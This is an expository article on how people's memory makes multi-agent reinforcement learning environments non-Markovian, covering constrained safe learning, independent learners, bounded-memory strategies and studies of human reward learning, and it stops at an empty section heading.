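# Non-Markovian environments in multi-agent reinforcement learning with people, and the safety problems they cause

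## The Markov property and safe learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Multi-agent reinforcement learning extends it to several learners in one environment, such as robots in a warehouse, cars at a junction or traffic lights along a road. Most of the theory, including most of its safety guarantees, assumes the Markov property, which means that, given the current state and action, the earlier past doesn't help predict the next state. This assumption may fail when people are involved. A pedestrian just startled by a car may behave differently at the next crossing, even if every position and speed looks the same as before. An environment is history-dependent, or non-Markovian, when its next state depends on earlier events that the agent's current state does not record. The problem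 arises with robots, vehicles, recommender systems and language models, because they all work among people.

### Agent, state, action, reward

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, introduces the vocabulary with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The learner is the *agent*, and everything outside its control is the *environment*. The robot's *state* is its battery charge, high or low. Its *actions* are searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one and, when the charge is low, recharging. The robot receives a *reward* of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. If it searches on high charge, the charge stays high with probability α and drops to low with probability 1 − α. If it searches on low charge, the battery runs out with probability 1 − β. A *policy*, written π(a|s),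 gives the probability of each action in each state.

The aim is to maximise the expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

With γ = 0.9, a can that arrives ten steps after the next one counts for about a third as much. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite, but it also makes the agent give less weight to the distant future, including any harm that occurs then.

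These pieces form a *Markov decision process*, the tuple ⟨S, A, R, p, γ⟩, where S is the set of states, A the actions, R the rewards, γ the discount factor, and p(s′|s, a) the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. For the can robot, p fits in a table of a few lines. The office workers appear in that table only as the average number of cans they bring while the robot waits. That number does not depend on the robot's past behavior, such as whether it has just run over someone's foot.

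### The Markov property

In symbols, the property reads:

$$\Pr(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t, S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, \dots, S_0, A_0) = \Pr(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$$

It lets an agent attach one number to each state, the expected return from there on under a policy π. That number obeys the Bellman equation:

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\pi(s')\big]$$

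The value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Many learning algorithms adjust their estimates towards this equality one step at a time. If two visits to the same state have different expected returns because of what happened earlier, a single value V(s) can only average them.

Sutton and Barto call the Markov property a restriction on the state, not on the process. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) make the same point about models in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*. Whether a system is Markovian depends on how it is described. If the dynamics depend on at most the last k states, a designer can always build an equivalent Markov model with a larger state, called the *augmented state*, that includes those k states.

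Adding history to the state can greatly increase the number of states. Boutilier and colleagues use the example of another office robot, which fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. Five locations, five degrees of tidiness and four yes-or-no features (whether there is mail, whether the robot has it, whether the user wants coffee and whether the robot has coffee) make 400 states. Keeping track of the last three states would make as many as 64 million. Adding history is therefore sound in principle but often impractical. Because whether an environment is Markovian depends on the state the agent uses, a claim that it is non-Markovian is incomplete unless it specifies that state.

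### Why stationarity is a different matter

A model is *stationary* if its transition probabilities are the same at every step. A Markov chain can be stationary or non-stationary. Boutilier and colleagues represent a stationary chain with a single matrix of probabilities and a non-stationary chain with a series of matrices, one for each step.

Suppose mail reaches the office with probability 0.3 in each quarter of an hour before noon and 0.05 in each one after. The process is non-stationary because its transition probabilities change during the day. It is still Markovian, because a robot that knows the time and the present state gains nothing from knowing what happened earlier. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models this case with time-indexed transitions p_t(s′|s, a). The policy is a series of sub-policies, one for each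 time step, because the best action in the same state may differ between morning and afternoon. Adding the time to the state makes the model stationary.

Now suppose the user asks for coffee whenever two hours have passed without a cup. This rule never changes, but the requests still depend on the past. None of the robot's 400 states records when the last cup came, and knowing the time of day does not help.

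Usage in the field is looser than this. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings. In probability theory, a process is strictly stationary when shifting it in time leaves all its joint distributions unchanged. For a controlled process, the related question is whether the transition and reward rules stay fixed. Reinforcement learning researchers use "non-stationarity" for almost anything that changes while the agent is interacting. A person who learns from the agent fits the last meaning, even if the person changes only because of what the agent did and not because time passed.

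### Several agents

The standard model for several agents is the *stochastic game*, or Markov game. Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\langle N, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}^1, \dots, \mathcal{A}^N, R^1, \dots, R^N, p, \gamma \rangle$$

where N is the number of agents, each agent i has its own actions and its own reward, and p gives the next state from the current state and everybody's actions together. Take a car and a pedestrian at a crossing. The state holds their positions and speeds, the car brakes or drives on, the pedestrian steps out or waits, and which of the four combinations occurs decides what happens next. Given the state and this *joint action*, the game has the Markov property by definition.

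An *independent learner* treats the other agents as part of its environment and does not observe their actions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier overview of the theory, warns that such a learner may never converge outside a few special settings, because the usual convergence proofs need a "stationary Markovian property" that fails when the other agents learn too. It adds that independent learning often works well enough in practice.

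That phrase combines two conditions, as do two surveys. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes the Markov property as "denoting a stationary environment", and *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says the property fails because the environment is no longer stationary. The 2017 survey also says that if the other agents are not learning, the environment is Markovian and single-agent algorithms suffice. This is right when the others respond only to the current state. But a pedestrian who steps out only if the same car stopped last time is not learning, and the car's environment is still non-Markovian because the pedestrian's behavior depends on a past encounter.

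Zhou and colleagues say that centralised training deals with non-Markovian environments when the agents are all machines. The agents pool their information while they learn, and afterwards each acts on its own observations. The pooled information cannot include a pedestrian's intentions.

### Safe learning as a constrained game

A designer could write safety into the reward as a penalty, but then the reward for saving enough time would outweigh the penalty for an accident. The usual alternative is to measure harm separately from reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Eitan Altman's 1999 work on constrained Markov decision processes, in which each step yields a cost as well as a reward and the policy must keep the expected total cost within a *cost limit*.

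For several agents, Zhou and colleagues define safe learning as a *constrained stochastic game*. The agents choose a joint policy **π** that solves

$$\max_{\boldsymbol{\pi}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \boldsymbol{a}_t, s_{t+1})\Big]
\quad \text{subject to} \quad
\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C^i_j(s_t, \boldsymbol{a}_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \le c^i_j$$

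for every agent i and every one of its costs j. In words: earn as much discounted reward as possible for the team, while each agent's expected discounted cost, of each kind, stays at or below its limit.

Versions differ in whose actions count towards a cost. In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), an agent's cost depends on the state and its own action, whereas Zhou and colleagues let it depend on the joint action. This difference matters at the crossing, where the danger of driving on depends on whether the pedestrian steps out at that moment. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) replaces the individual limits with one shared cost and one budget per episode for the whole team.

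The limit allows serious risks because it constrains only the expected, discounted cost. A policy with a one-in-ten chance of an immediate collision of cost 1, and no other risk, satisfies a limit of 0.1. At γ = 0.9, a collision of the same cost fifty steps ahead counts for only about 0.005. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this limit with constraints that must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance between vehicles or a maximum torque on a robot's joint, where one violation can ruin the hardware. Such constraints are hard to learn, and engineers often enforce them from outside the policy. A *shield* is a component that does this by blocking or replacing actions that a model of the environment marks as unsafe.

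To meet an expected-cost limit d, many algorithms put a price λ on harm. They train the agent on reward minus λ times cost, then adjust the price by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

where J_c(π) is the policy's expected discounted cost and α is here a step size. The price rises while the policy overspends and falls when there is room to spare. Behind this stands a theorem of Altman's: in a finite constrained process, some optimal policy looks only at the current state and ignores the time, though it may have to randomise between actions. An agent without a memory therefore loses nothing, provided that the process really is Markovian in that state.

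The algorithm sets the policies of all N agents, but it cannot set the policy of a person, such as a pedestrian. The designer has to model the person's behaviour in the transition function p instead, and p can account only for what the state records. Some of what matters may lie in a *hidden human state*, a quantity inside the person, such as trust, intent or fatigue, that affects behaviour and that the agent must infer.

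### The claim that people make the environment non-Markovian

Zhou and colleagues mention this difficulty briefly in their list of the limits of current work on safe multi-agent learning. They say that methods suit small groups, that most research assumes an unchanging environment, and that learning in human society needs constraints to protect people. They then add that "human interactions lead to a non-Markov environment", but give no derivation, example or citation.

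The survey's wording varies elsewhere. Its introduction says it will discuss an environment that is "non-Markovian due to human intervention", but the relevant passage is headed "Non-stationarity due to Human Intervention" and is about change over time. People keep acting on the system, and the experts who write the reward function will rewrite it as human needs change. A separate passage, on the diversity of human behaviour, notes that existing models of people leave out the influence that machines may have on them. In introducing stochastic games, the survey calls the environment non-Markovian for every agent merely because the next state depends on everyone's actions. That claim is too strong, since the environment stays Markovian for an agent whose partner has a fixed response to the current state.

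Any of these claims can hold without the others. A reward function that experts revise every January is non-stationary but may be Markovian. The coffee drinker is history-dependent but stationary. If a person trusts a robot less each time it cuts in front of them, their trust depends on the robot's own past actions.

The distinction between slow drift and memory matters for safety because they need different remedies. An engineer can handle slow drift by continuing to retrain on recent data, but retraining alone does little when people's reactions depend on earlier events. A car that cannot tell a startled pedestrian from a calm one will average over both, however recent its data, and so underestimate the danger when the pedestrian is startled. It needs a record of what happened or an estimate of the pedestrian's state of mind. If the car's own driving startled the pedestrian, engineers who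 attribute the problem to a changing environment will treat the risk as outside their control, even though a gentler driving policy would have removed it. Wibowo and colleagues make a similar point about testing, that withstanding one kind of change does not show that a method can withstand another.

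## When a person who remembers makes the environment history-dependent

Zhou and colleagues remarked, without deriving it, that human interactions lead to a non-Markov environment. A derivation does exist for the similar case where the partner is a learning machine, and it also applies to people under conditions an engineer can check.

### A robot and a person at a doorway

Suppose a delivery robot and an office worker repeatedly meet at a narrow doorway. At each meeting, the robot goes or waits and the person steps in or holds back, with both choosing at the same time. The person remembers only what the robot did last time, and steps in with probability 0.5 if it waited and 0.1 if it went. The robot's state includes only positions and speeds, which are the same at every meeting.

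During a trial the robot goes on 90% of meetings and waits on the other 10%, at random. An engineer who counts how often the person stepped in will find a rate of about

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.14$$

On any given day, the person acts with probability 0.1 or 0.5, depending on the last meeting, and never with probability 0.14. A longer trial would only estimate the 0.14 average more precisely. That average depends on both the person and the robot's policy during the trial. If the robot had waited at 90% of meetings, the same person would have produced a rate of 0.46. If an engineer plans with 0.14 and then changes how often the robot waits, the rate will change too, and near-misses may become more common than planned.

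Learning algorithms end up with the same average. Q-learning, a standard one, keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, its running estimate of what follows from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove that the table can converge even when the Markov property fails. They require that the process settles into stable long-run frequencies and that every pair of state and action keeps recurring. They work with costs to be minimised, and the limit solves

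$$Q^*(s,a) = C^*(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P^*(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{b} Q^*(s',b)$$

where C\* is the average cost that followed action a in state s, and P\* is the share of those occasions on which s′ came next. At the doorway, the 0.14 sits inside P\*. The table converges to the right answer for a person who steps in 14% of the time whatever the robot did before, and no such person exists.

Several related results describe this imaginary process. Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, find a limit of the same form for an agent that follows a fixed randomised policy while it learns. Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, extends the analysis from tables to linear approximations of a policy's value. Borkar (2026), in *Stochastic approximation in non-markovian environments revisited*,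 uses the term "Markov mimic" for a Markov process with the same one-step statistics as the real one. Borkar also allows for processes whose starting point has a permanent effect. If a person's first encounter with a robot fixed their habits permanently, two identical robots could converge to different values. In all these cases the learning curve flattens as it would in a Markovian environment, so convergence is not evidence that the state was adequate.

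### The theorem for partners who learn

Researchers had long suspected that learning partners break the Markov property. Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat (2011), in *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian*, turned the suspicion into formal conditions. They take the standpoint of an independent learner. With two agents, the first one's *local transition function* is the game's transition function averaged over the second one's policy:

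$$T_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

If the second agent's policy π₂ is a fixed response to the current state, T₁ is an ordinary transition function. If the agent learns, its policy depends on its experience, so we write π₂ʰ for its policy after history h.

Two further ideas are needed. The second agent has *divergent learning paths* if different histories can bring the game to the same state and leave that agent with different policies there. Its actions have *observable effects* if they make a difference to what the first agent registers, here the next state. The environment is then non-Markovian for the first agent if three conditions hold:

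1. Two possible histories h and g, of the same length, end in the same state s.
2. The second agent's policies at s differ after h and after g.
3. For some action a₁ of the first agent, this difference changes the probability of some next state s′.

After h, the probability of reaching s′ with action a₁ is the sum above with π₂ʰ. After g, it is the same sum with π₂ᵍ in place of π₂ʰ. By the third condition, the two sums differ even though the current state and action are the same, which violates the Markov property.

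Because h and g have the same length, the same amount of time has passed after both. Adding the time to the state therefore would not restore the Markov property, which rules out mere drift in the environment as the explanation. The third condition is stricter than it looks. When the second agent has two actions with different effects on s′, any change in its policy changes the distribution of s′. With three actions, a policy change can leave that distribution the same. Suppose the three actions block an aisle with probability 0, 0.5 and 1. If the agent switches from always taking the second action to an even mix of the first and third, the aisle is still blocked half the time.

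Laurent and colleagues illustrate their conditions with a case study of Q-learning. A simpler, invented example shows the mechanism. Robots A and B meet repeatedly in a warehouse aisle, and each time, each robot either goes or waits. B is a Q-learner that considers only the immediate reward, which is 1 for getting through, −1 for a jam and 0 for waiting. It keeps a value for each action, starting at 0, and after each meeting it moves the value of the action it took halfway towards the reward. It takes the higher-valued action with probability 0.9 and breaks ties at random.

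Suppose B goes at the first meeting. If A waited, B gets through, B's value for going rises to 0.5, and B will go next time with probability 0.9. If A went too, they jam, B's value for going drops to −0.5, and B will go next time with probability 0.1. Both robots then return to their starting positions, so A's state is the same in either case. If A now goes, the probability of a jam is 0.9 when A waited the first time and 0.1 when it went.

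Remembering the last meeting would help A, but not enough. With this step size, B's most recent reward for going always outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so B's behaviour depends on how its last attempt to go turned out. B may have waited any number of times since then, so no fixed number of remembered meetings is guaranteed to include that attempt.

Independent learners still often perform well. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) offers one explanation. In its game, four agents learn together, and the team earns reward when its members correctly predict one another's actions. Agents with a memory scored 9.97, agents without one scored 9.59, and even agents that received no observations scored about 9. The agents had learned simple conventions that made their actions predictable without observations. When the researchers replaced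 two of the four with agents that followed fixed policies, every version scored below 5.

The researchers then trained new agents from scratch alongside two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions, starting each episode at a random point in the cycle. This time memory helped. Agents with recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past forward, learned to predict their partners, while memoryless agents did worse and agents without observations failed. A high score among machines that learned together is therefore weak evidence of how a robot will cope with a partner who took no part in its training, and most people will not have taken part.

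### What has to be true of a person

The theorem concerns learning algorithms, but its proof doesn't depend on B updating a table. It requires only a rule that links the past to present behaviour, and that rule could be a habit, a grudge or growing trust. For a particular person and robot, the conditions are that the person acts differently in the same situation depending on what happened before, that this difference affects the robot's next state or reward, and that the robot's state omits the relevant part of the past.

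Some people don't meet all three conditions. A pedestrian who looks only at the gap in the traffic is Markovian for every car whose state includes the gap. A passenger who resents a car's hard braking but never acts on it remembers the braking, but the memory has no observable effects. If a worker slows down every afternoon, whatever the robot does, the state only needs to include the time of day. The doorway example meets all three conditions, because "waited last time" and "went last time" are equally long histories that end in the same state.

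A yes to all three questions proves only that the Markov property fails, and the failure may be very small. If the person at the doorway stepped in with probabilities 0.14 and 0.13 instead of 0.5 and 0.1, the same theorem would apply, but the difference would matter to few engineers. The size of the effect depends on how much real people remember and act on, and only experiments can measure that.

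### Partners with a fixed memory

A learning partner's actions may depend on its whole past. The problem becomes manageable, at least in theory, if the partner has limited memory and follows a fixed rule. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, study *K-memory strategies*, which are rules for choosing actions based on the current state and at most the last K steps, where each step consists of a state and everyone's actions in it. The person at the doorway uses a strategy of this kind with K = 1.

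Let h stand for the last K steps. Against partners who all use K-memory strategies, the agent can treat the pair (h, s) as its augmented state. If it takes action aᵢ and the others take a₋ᵢ, the new window h′ is h with the latest step added and the oldest dropped, and

$$\Pr(h', s' \mid h, s, a_i) = \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h, s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Nothing on the right-hand side is older than K steps, so the Markov property holds for the augmented state. The agent therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and some best response always picks the same action for a given pair (h, s). Zhu and Lin show that no other strategy does better, even with unlimited memory. If the partners' memories differ in length, K is the length of the longest one, because an event that only one partner remembers can still change what happens next.

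Others have reached the same conclusion in narrower settings. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) covers games without a changing state, and *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) includes a version for opponents with bounded memory.

Augmenting the state solves the problem completely at the doorway. The state needs only one extra bit, for whether the robot went or waited last time, and the trial data already show how often the person steps in after each. Of 1,000 meetings, about 100 followed a wait, and the person stepped in at about 50 of them. About 900 followed a go, and the person stepped in at about 90 of them. The 0.14 came from pooling the two groups.

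Larger problems are another matter. With |S| states and |A| joint actions, the number of augmented states is

$$|S| \times (|S| \times |A|)^K$$

With 100 states and 25 joint actions (two agents with five actions each), remembering one step gives 250,000 augmented states, remembering two gives 625 million, and remembering three (K = 3) gives about 1.6 trillion. A robot that visited a new one every second would need about 50,000 years to see them all. Many of these combinations could never occur in practice, but learning would still need far more data than anyone can collect with people.

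K is measured in the agent's steps, which are often short. If a robot makes ten decisions a second and a person stays wary for a minute after a scare, K is 600.

Knowing what the person remembers is more useful than knowing how far back they remember. If the person reacts only to the robot's last three actions, and not to the positions and other details that went with them, the 1.6 trillion augmented states shrink to 100 × 5³ = 12,500. A long memory can also be simple. If a person never walks in front of a robot again after one collision, no finite K is enough, because the collision may have happened any number of steps ago, but a single bit can record whether it happened. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states the result in a form that covers this case. If the agent's partners follow fixed rules and their memories can be in only finitely many conditions,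 the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose state combines the environment's state with the condition of those memories, as long as the agent can observe both.

All these results assume that the partners' rules stay the same. Zhu and Lin also assume that the agent sees its partners' actions, which an independent learner does not. A person may well follow a fixed rule for an afternoon but change it over a month of getting used to the robot.

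### Partners of unknown type

A robot in a public building meets many people, each with their own fixed habits. Zhu and Lin model this as a partner whose strategy is drawn at random from a known set before the interaction starts and then stays fixed. They call this a mixed strategy. Because the strategy lasts, the agent has something to find out about the partner, which it would not if the partner picked a new strategy at every step, even in the same overall proportions.

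As an exception, Zhu and Lin's Theorem 5 states that the two kinds of partner yield the same payoff in repeated games with a single state and memoryless types. Their proof covers only agents that ignore history, and the payoffs can differ for an agent with memory. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing which side of a coin its partner will show and loses 1 for a wrong guess. Half of all partners always show heads and the other half always show tails. No strategy earns more than 0 on average against a partner who instead picks a side at random each round. But if the partner is drawn from this population, an agent with memory learns the partner's type in the first round and guesses correctly in every later round. Those wins have a discounted total of 9 when γ = 0.9.

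When types of visitor are harder to tell apart, any fixed amount of memory may be too little. Suppose the doorway has two equally common kinds of visitor. Both hold back nine times in ten after the robot went, but after it waited, the bolder kind steps in with probability 0.5 and the cautious kind with probability 0.1. The robot has waited at each of 20 meetings with the same visitor, who stepped in at 8 of them but at none of the last three. The last three meetings alone give a probability of about 85% that this visitor is the cautious kind, but all 20 together give a probability of more than 99% for the bolder kind. Remembering more meetings helps, but however many the robot remembers, evidence from older ones could still reverse its conclusion.

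The best response also becomes hard to compute. Zhu and Lin show that finding it amounts to solving a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a decision process whose state the agent cannot fully see, in this case because the partner's type is hidden. Earlier work had proved that no algorithm can optimally solve every POMDP with an unlimited horizon. Unknown types are a special case because the hidden part never changes, and exactly how hard that case is remains an open question. Zhu and Lin prove that it is as hard as another open problem, planning when one of several sets of rules applies and the agent is not told which. They conjecture that a mixture of just a few K-memory strategies is enough to make the best response uncomputable. For a robot that needs only a good response, the practical obstacle is more likely to be listing the possible types.

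### Is this only partial observability?

A sceptic may object that the environment is still Markovian. If the state included everything that had ever happened, earlier events would add no information. On this view, the robot only partially observes a Markovian environment, a problem that POMDPs have long been used to model.

The mathematics behind the objection is correct. Garrido-Merchán proves that a repeated game is Markovian when the state is the full history, and that a fixed partner with a finite but unseen memory gives the agent a POMDP. But Garrido-Merchán also calls the first correspondence "exact and useless". The number of histories grows exponentially with time, and none occurs twice in the same run, so a robot that used the full history as its state would never get a second sample of any state. Kara and Yüksel's convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires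 every state to keep recurring.

The objection also misdescribes the doorway example, where nothing was hidden from the robot. The robot itself performed the action that the person reacts to, but its designers left that action out of the state. Storing one extra bit solves the problem, while a better sensor would not help. In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) make a related point about AI agents that delegate tasks to one another. Whether one agent accepts a burdensome task may depend on how the other behaved before, even if both see the current state in full.

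In other cases the robot cannot observe the relevant past. For example, a different robot may have bumped into this person yesterday. A POMDP is then the right model, and the robot needs a belief about the person or a recurrent network that learns to form something like one. The designer still has to decide what the hidden state contains, what values it can take and how it changes. Garrido-Merchán's result requires the partner's rule to be fixed, so the reduction no longer holds when the partners are learning at the same time. A designer could restore the Markov property by adding the person's entire mind to the hidden state, but nobody could estimate that state.

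The objection is right about terminology and often helps identify the remedy, but it doesn't justify an agent that has already been built without a memory. Safety guarantees for that agent depend on the Markov property of the state it actually uses, and its estimate for the doorway is 0.14 whichever term is used.

### What memory makes possible

A partner's memory complicates learning, but it also allows forms of cooperation that memoryless agents cannot sustain. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting therefore scores higher in any single round, whatever the other player does. If the game repeats and neither player remembers anything, the only *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither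 player can gain by changing only their own, is for both to defect every time.

One step of memory changes this. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects. Either strategy can sustain cooperation if the players care enough about later rounds. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ), while a defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Garrido-Merchán calculates that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when γ is at least 1/2. Tit-for-tat punishes a defection for only one round, so sustaining cooperation requires a γ of at least 2/3.

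Between those two thresholds, a learning agent will learn to exploit a forgiving partner. Against tit-for-tat, the agent faces a Markov decision process with two states, defined by the partner's next move. At γ = 0.6, cooperating throughout is worth 7.5 and defecting throughout 6.5. The best policy, worth about 7.8, is to defect when the partner is about to cooperate and cooperate when the partner is about to defect, so that the partner forgives and the cycle repeats. A designer who picks a discount factor to speed up training may therefore also determine whether the agent keeps cooperating with people who reciprocate.

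Zhu and Lin prove that for every K there is an equilibrium in which all players use K-memory strategies, and that any payoffs the players can reach in equilibrium with a short memory remain reachable with a longer one. Some of the equilibria that longer memory adds are unfair, so memory makes fair cooperation possible without making it likely. According to the folk theorem, a classic result, sufficiently patient players with full memories can sustain almost any division of payoffs that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could impose. In the prisoner's dilemma, that includes 3 for each player, but also about 4.3 for one and 1.01 for the other.

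Lu and colleagues give a two-step example in which history matters although both agents see the whole state. Agent A can first give up 0.1 to provide agent B with a benefit of 1, and B can then give A a benefit of 9 without losing anything. If B helps only when A helped first, A can expect 8.9 and B can expect 6. When policies depend on the current state alone, B never gets more than 5 in any equilibrium Lu and colleagues found, because A has no reason to help. A can still do well, getting 9 in one of those equilibria. The example is a mild test of reciprocity because B loses nothing by returning the favour, whereas a person who holds a door for a robot gives up some time.

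Memory would help at the doorway too. If neither party remembers what happened before, the robot goes with a fixed probability p and the person steps in with a fixed probability q, so they clash with probability pq. They can avoid clashes altogether only if one of them never goes first. Taking turns is fairer and just as safe, but both have to remember who went last. A light above the door showing whose turn it is would also work, because that information would then be part of the current state, which even a memoryless robot can use.

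## How much of the past shapes what people do

The best evidence on how much people remember and act on covers short periods, because most laboratory tasks last an hour or less.

### Seconds: handling objects

Robots often learn manual skills by imitating a person who operates the robot's arm by remote control. Most of these robots use only the latest one or two camera frames to predict a short series of movements, then carry out several before using new frames. Some systems go half a second to a second without using a new frame, and during that time they cannot react to a hand that enters their path.

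Robots trained on human demonstrations tend to do worse when they look after every movement, even though looking more often should help them correct mistakes sooner. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the human demonstrators, whom they call "inevitably non-Markovian". Even when people try not to, they draw on earlier events, private preferences and other information that the robot's cameras do not record. For example, someone who pauses before picking up a table leg knows how long the pause has lasted. A robot that has learned to pause there cannot tell this from two frames of a motionless arm, so it cannot tell when to move on. In simulation, such robots repeatedly lined up with the table leg without grasping it. Carrying out several movements without looking gets the robot past the point where it would hesitate.

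Zeng and colleagues measured the robots' success and did not measure the demonstrators' memory. They trained robots on four simulated tasks and varied how many movements the robots made between looks, from 1 to 15. With human demonstrations, success peaked at an intermediate number. With demonstrations from a script that used only the current and previous frames, the robots did best when they looked after every movement. For one task, assembling a table, they then added human-like quirks to the script, including pauses of up to 16 steps, and success again peaked at an intermediate number. A longer record also helped. With 200 human demonstrations of this task, the most successful robots with two frames looked after every six movements, while the most successful with 16 or 20 frames looked after every one or two.

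This is good evidence that unrecorded history in the demonstrations can cause the problem. It doesn't show how much of the past people use, because the researchers designed the pauses to resemble human ones instead of timing real ones. They also assume, plausibly, that human demonstrators are always non-Markovian. The longer record improved reaction time more than success rate. After 1,000 demonstrations from the script with quirks, the best robots with a long record succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best with two frames. But the robots with the long record looked again after at most three movements, while those with two frames did so only after six.

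### A session: learning from rewards

Psychologists usually model learning within a session as a running average. The person keeps a value Q(a) for each option a. After choosing a and receiving reward r, the person moves that value part of the way towards r:

$$Q_{t+1}(a) = Q_t(a) + \alpha\,\big(r_t - Q_t(a)\big)$$

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old rewards lose their influence. Every earlier reward from an option contributes to its value, so the value can't be computed exactly from only the last K choices and their rewards. But each new value depends only on the old value and the latest reward, so adding this running average to the state is enough to account for the earlier rewards. If a person learned this way from four options, a designer would need to add only four numbers to the state, and an agent that saw the person's choices and rewards could estimate them.

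In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026), Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues had 862 people in Britain choose repeatedly online among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points. Each option's payoff drifted independently, so past experience was useful but went out of date. Each block had 150 choices, and most people played five blocks. The full dataset contains 617,871 choices.

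The researchers started from the best conventional model they could find and replaced its parts with neural networks, removing one restriction at a time. They trained each model on data from 80% of the people, used 10% to choose its settings and tested it on the remaining 10%. Random guessing would predict 25% of choices correctly.

| Model | What it carries from one choice to the next | Choices predicted |
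|---|---|---|
| Best conventional model | A running value for each option, and the last choice | 60.6% |
| Same design, with networks in place of the formulas | The same | 60.8% |
| Networks that also use the values of the other options | A value and a habit score for each option | 65.4% |
| Networks with a separate memory | Flexible summaries of past rewards and past choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | Any summary of the past | 68.3% |

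Replacing the formulas with networks did not significantly improve accuracy on its own. The networks could have learned any update rule, but they learned one close to the ordinary running average. Accuracy rose only when the update could also use information about the options the person had not chosen, and it rose again when the update could use information about the past. The model with a separate memory was as accurate as the unrestricted network.

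Eckstein and colleagues conclude that explaining human choices takes flexible memory variables as well as a few running averages. The third model in the table also matters to a designer who must decide how large the state should be. It carries only eight numbers from one choice to the next, yet it gains 4.6 of the 7.5 percentage points that separate the second model from the last. More than half of the improvement therefore came from using a small state better, and the other 2.9 points needed a richer memory.

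A running average of past rewards doesn't capture how people react to rising and falling rewards. Suppose someone has chosen the same option twice in a row, and it gave 60 points the second time. According to a running average, they should be more likely to choose it a third time if it gave 80 points the first time than if it gave 40. People were instead more likely to choose it again if it first gave 40, as if they expected a rising reward to keep rising.

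To measure how long past rewards affected the trained memory model, the researchers gave it long runs of high or low rewards, followed by the same test reward. The effect of the earlier run took up to several dozen choices to disappear, which is between one minute and a few minutes at roughly two to six seconds a choice. The model's response to a constant reward also changed during a block, which the researchers interpret as a move from exploring to exploiting. Fatigue could produce a similar change, and including the time since the start in the state would capture some of this drift.

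The memory model's advantage may come partly from differences between people, because a person's early choices reveal what kind of player they are. Further checks by Eckstein and colleagues suggest that this does not explain their main results, though it may contribute. Either way, an agent needs to know the person's earlier choices.

People also seem to store individual events. In *Explicit memory representations in decisions from experience*, participants sampled payouts from two lotteries, and some then had to disregard particular payouts before choosing. This substantially changed their preferences. Someone who remembered only an average would find it hard to disregard a single payout. If people remember encounters with robots in the same way, one bad encounter could affect their behaviour in ways that the average of their encounters would not predict.

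Modelling more of the past will not make people fully predictable. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) pooled data from 1,392 people who chose between two slot machines in a series of short games. Neural networks fitted the choices better than the standard model, but information from earlier games added little. Prediction accuracy was still about five percentage points lower when players had six free choices ahead of them than when they had one. Luo and colleagues conclude that much of this extra variation is random. Each game had new payoffs, so players had little reason to remember earlier games, and the result may not hold where people meet the same partner again. Still, a designer who keeps adding history to the state will eventually be fitting noise. Even the best models in a four-option task failed to predict almost a third of choices.

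### Repeated meetings: short memories and different types

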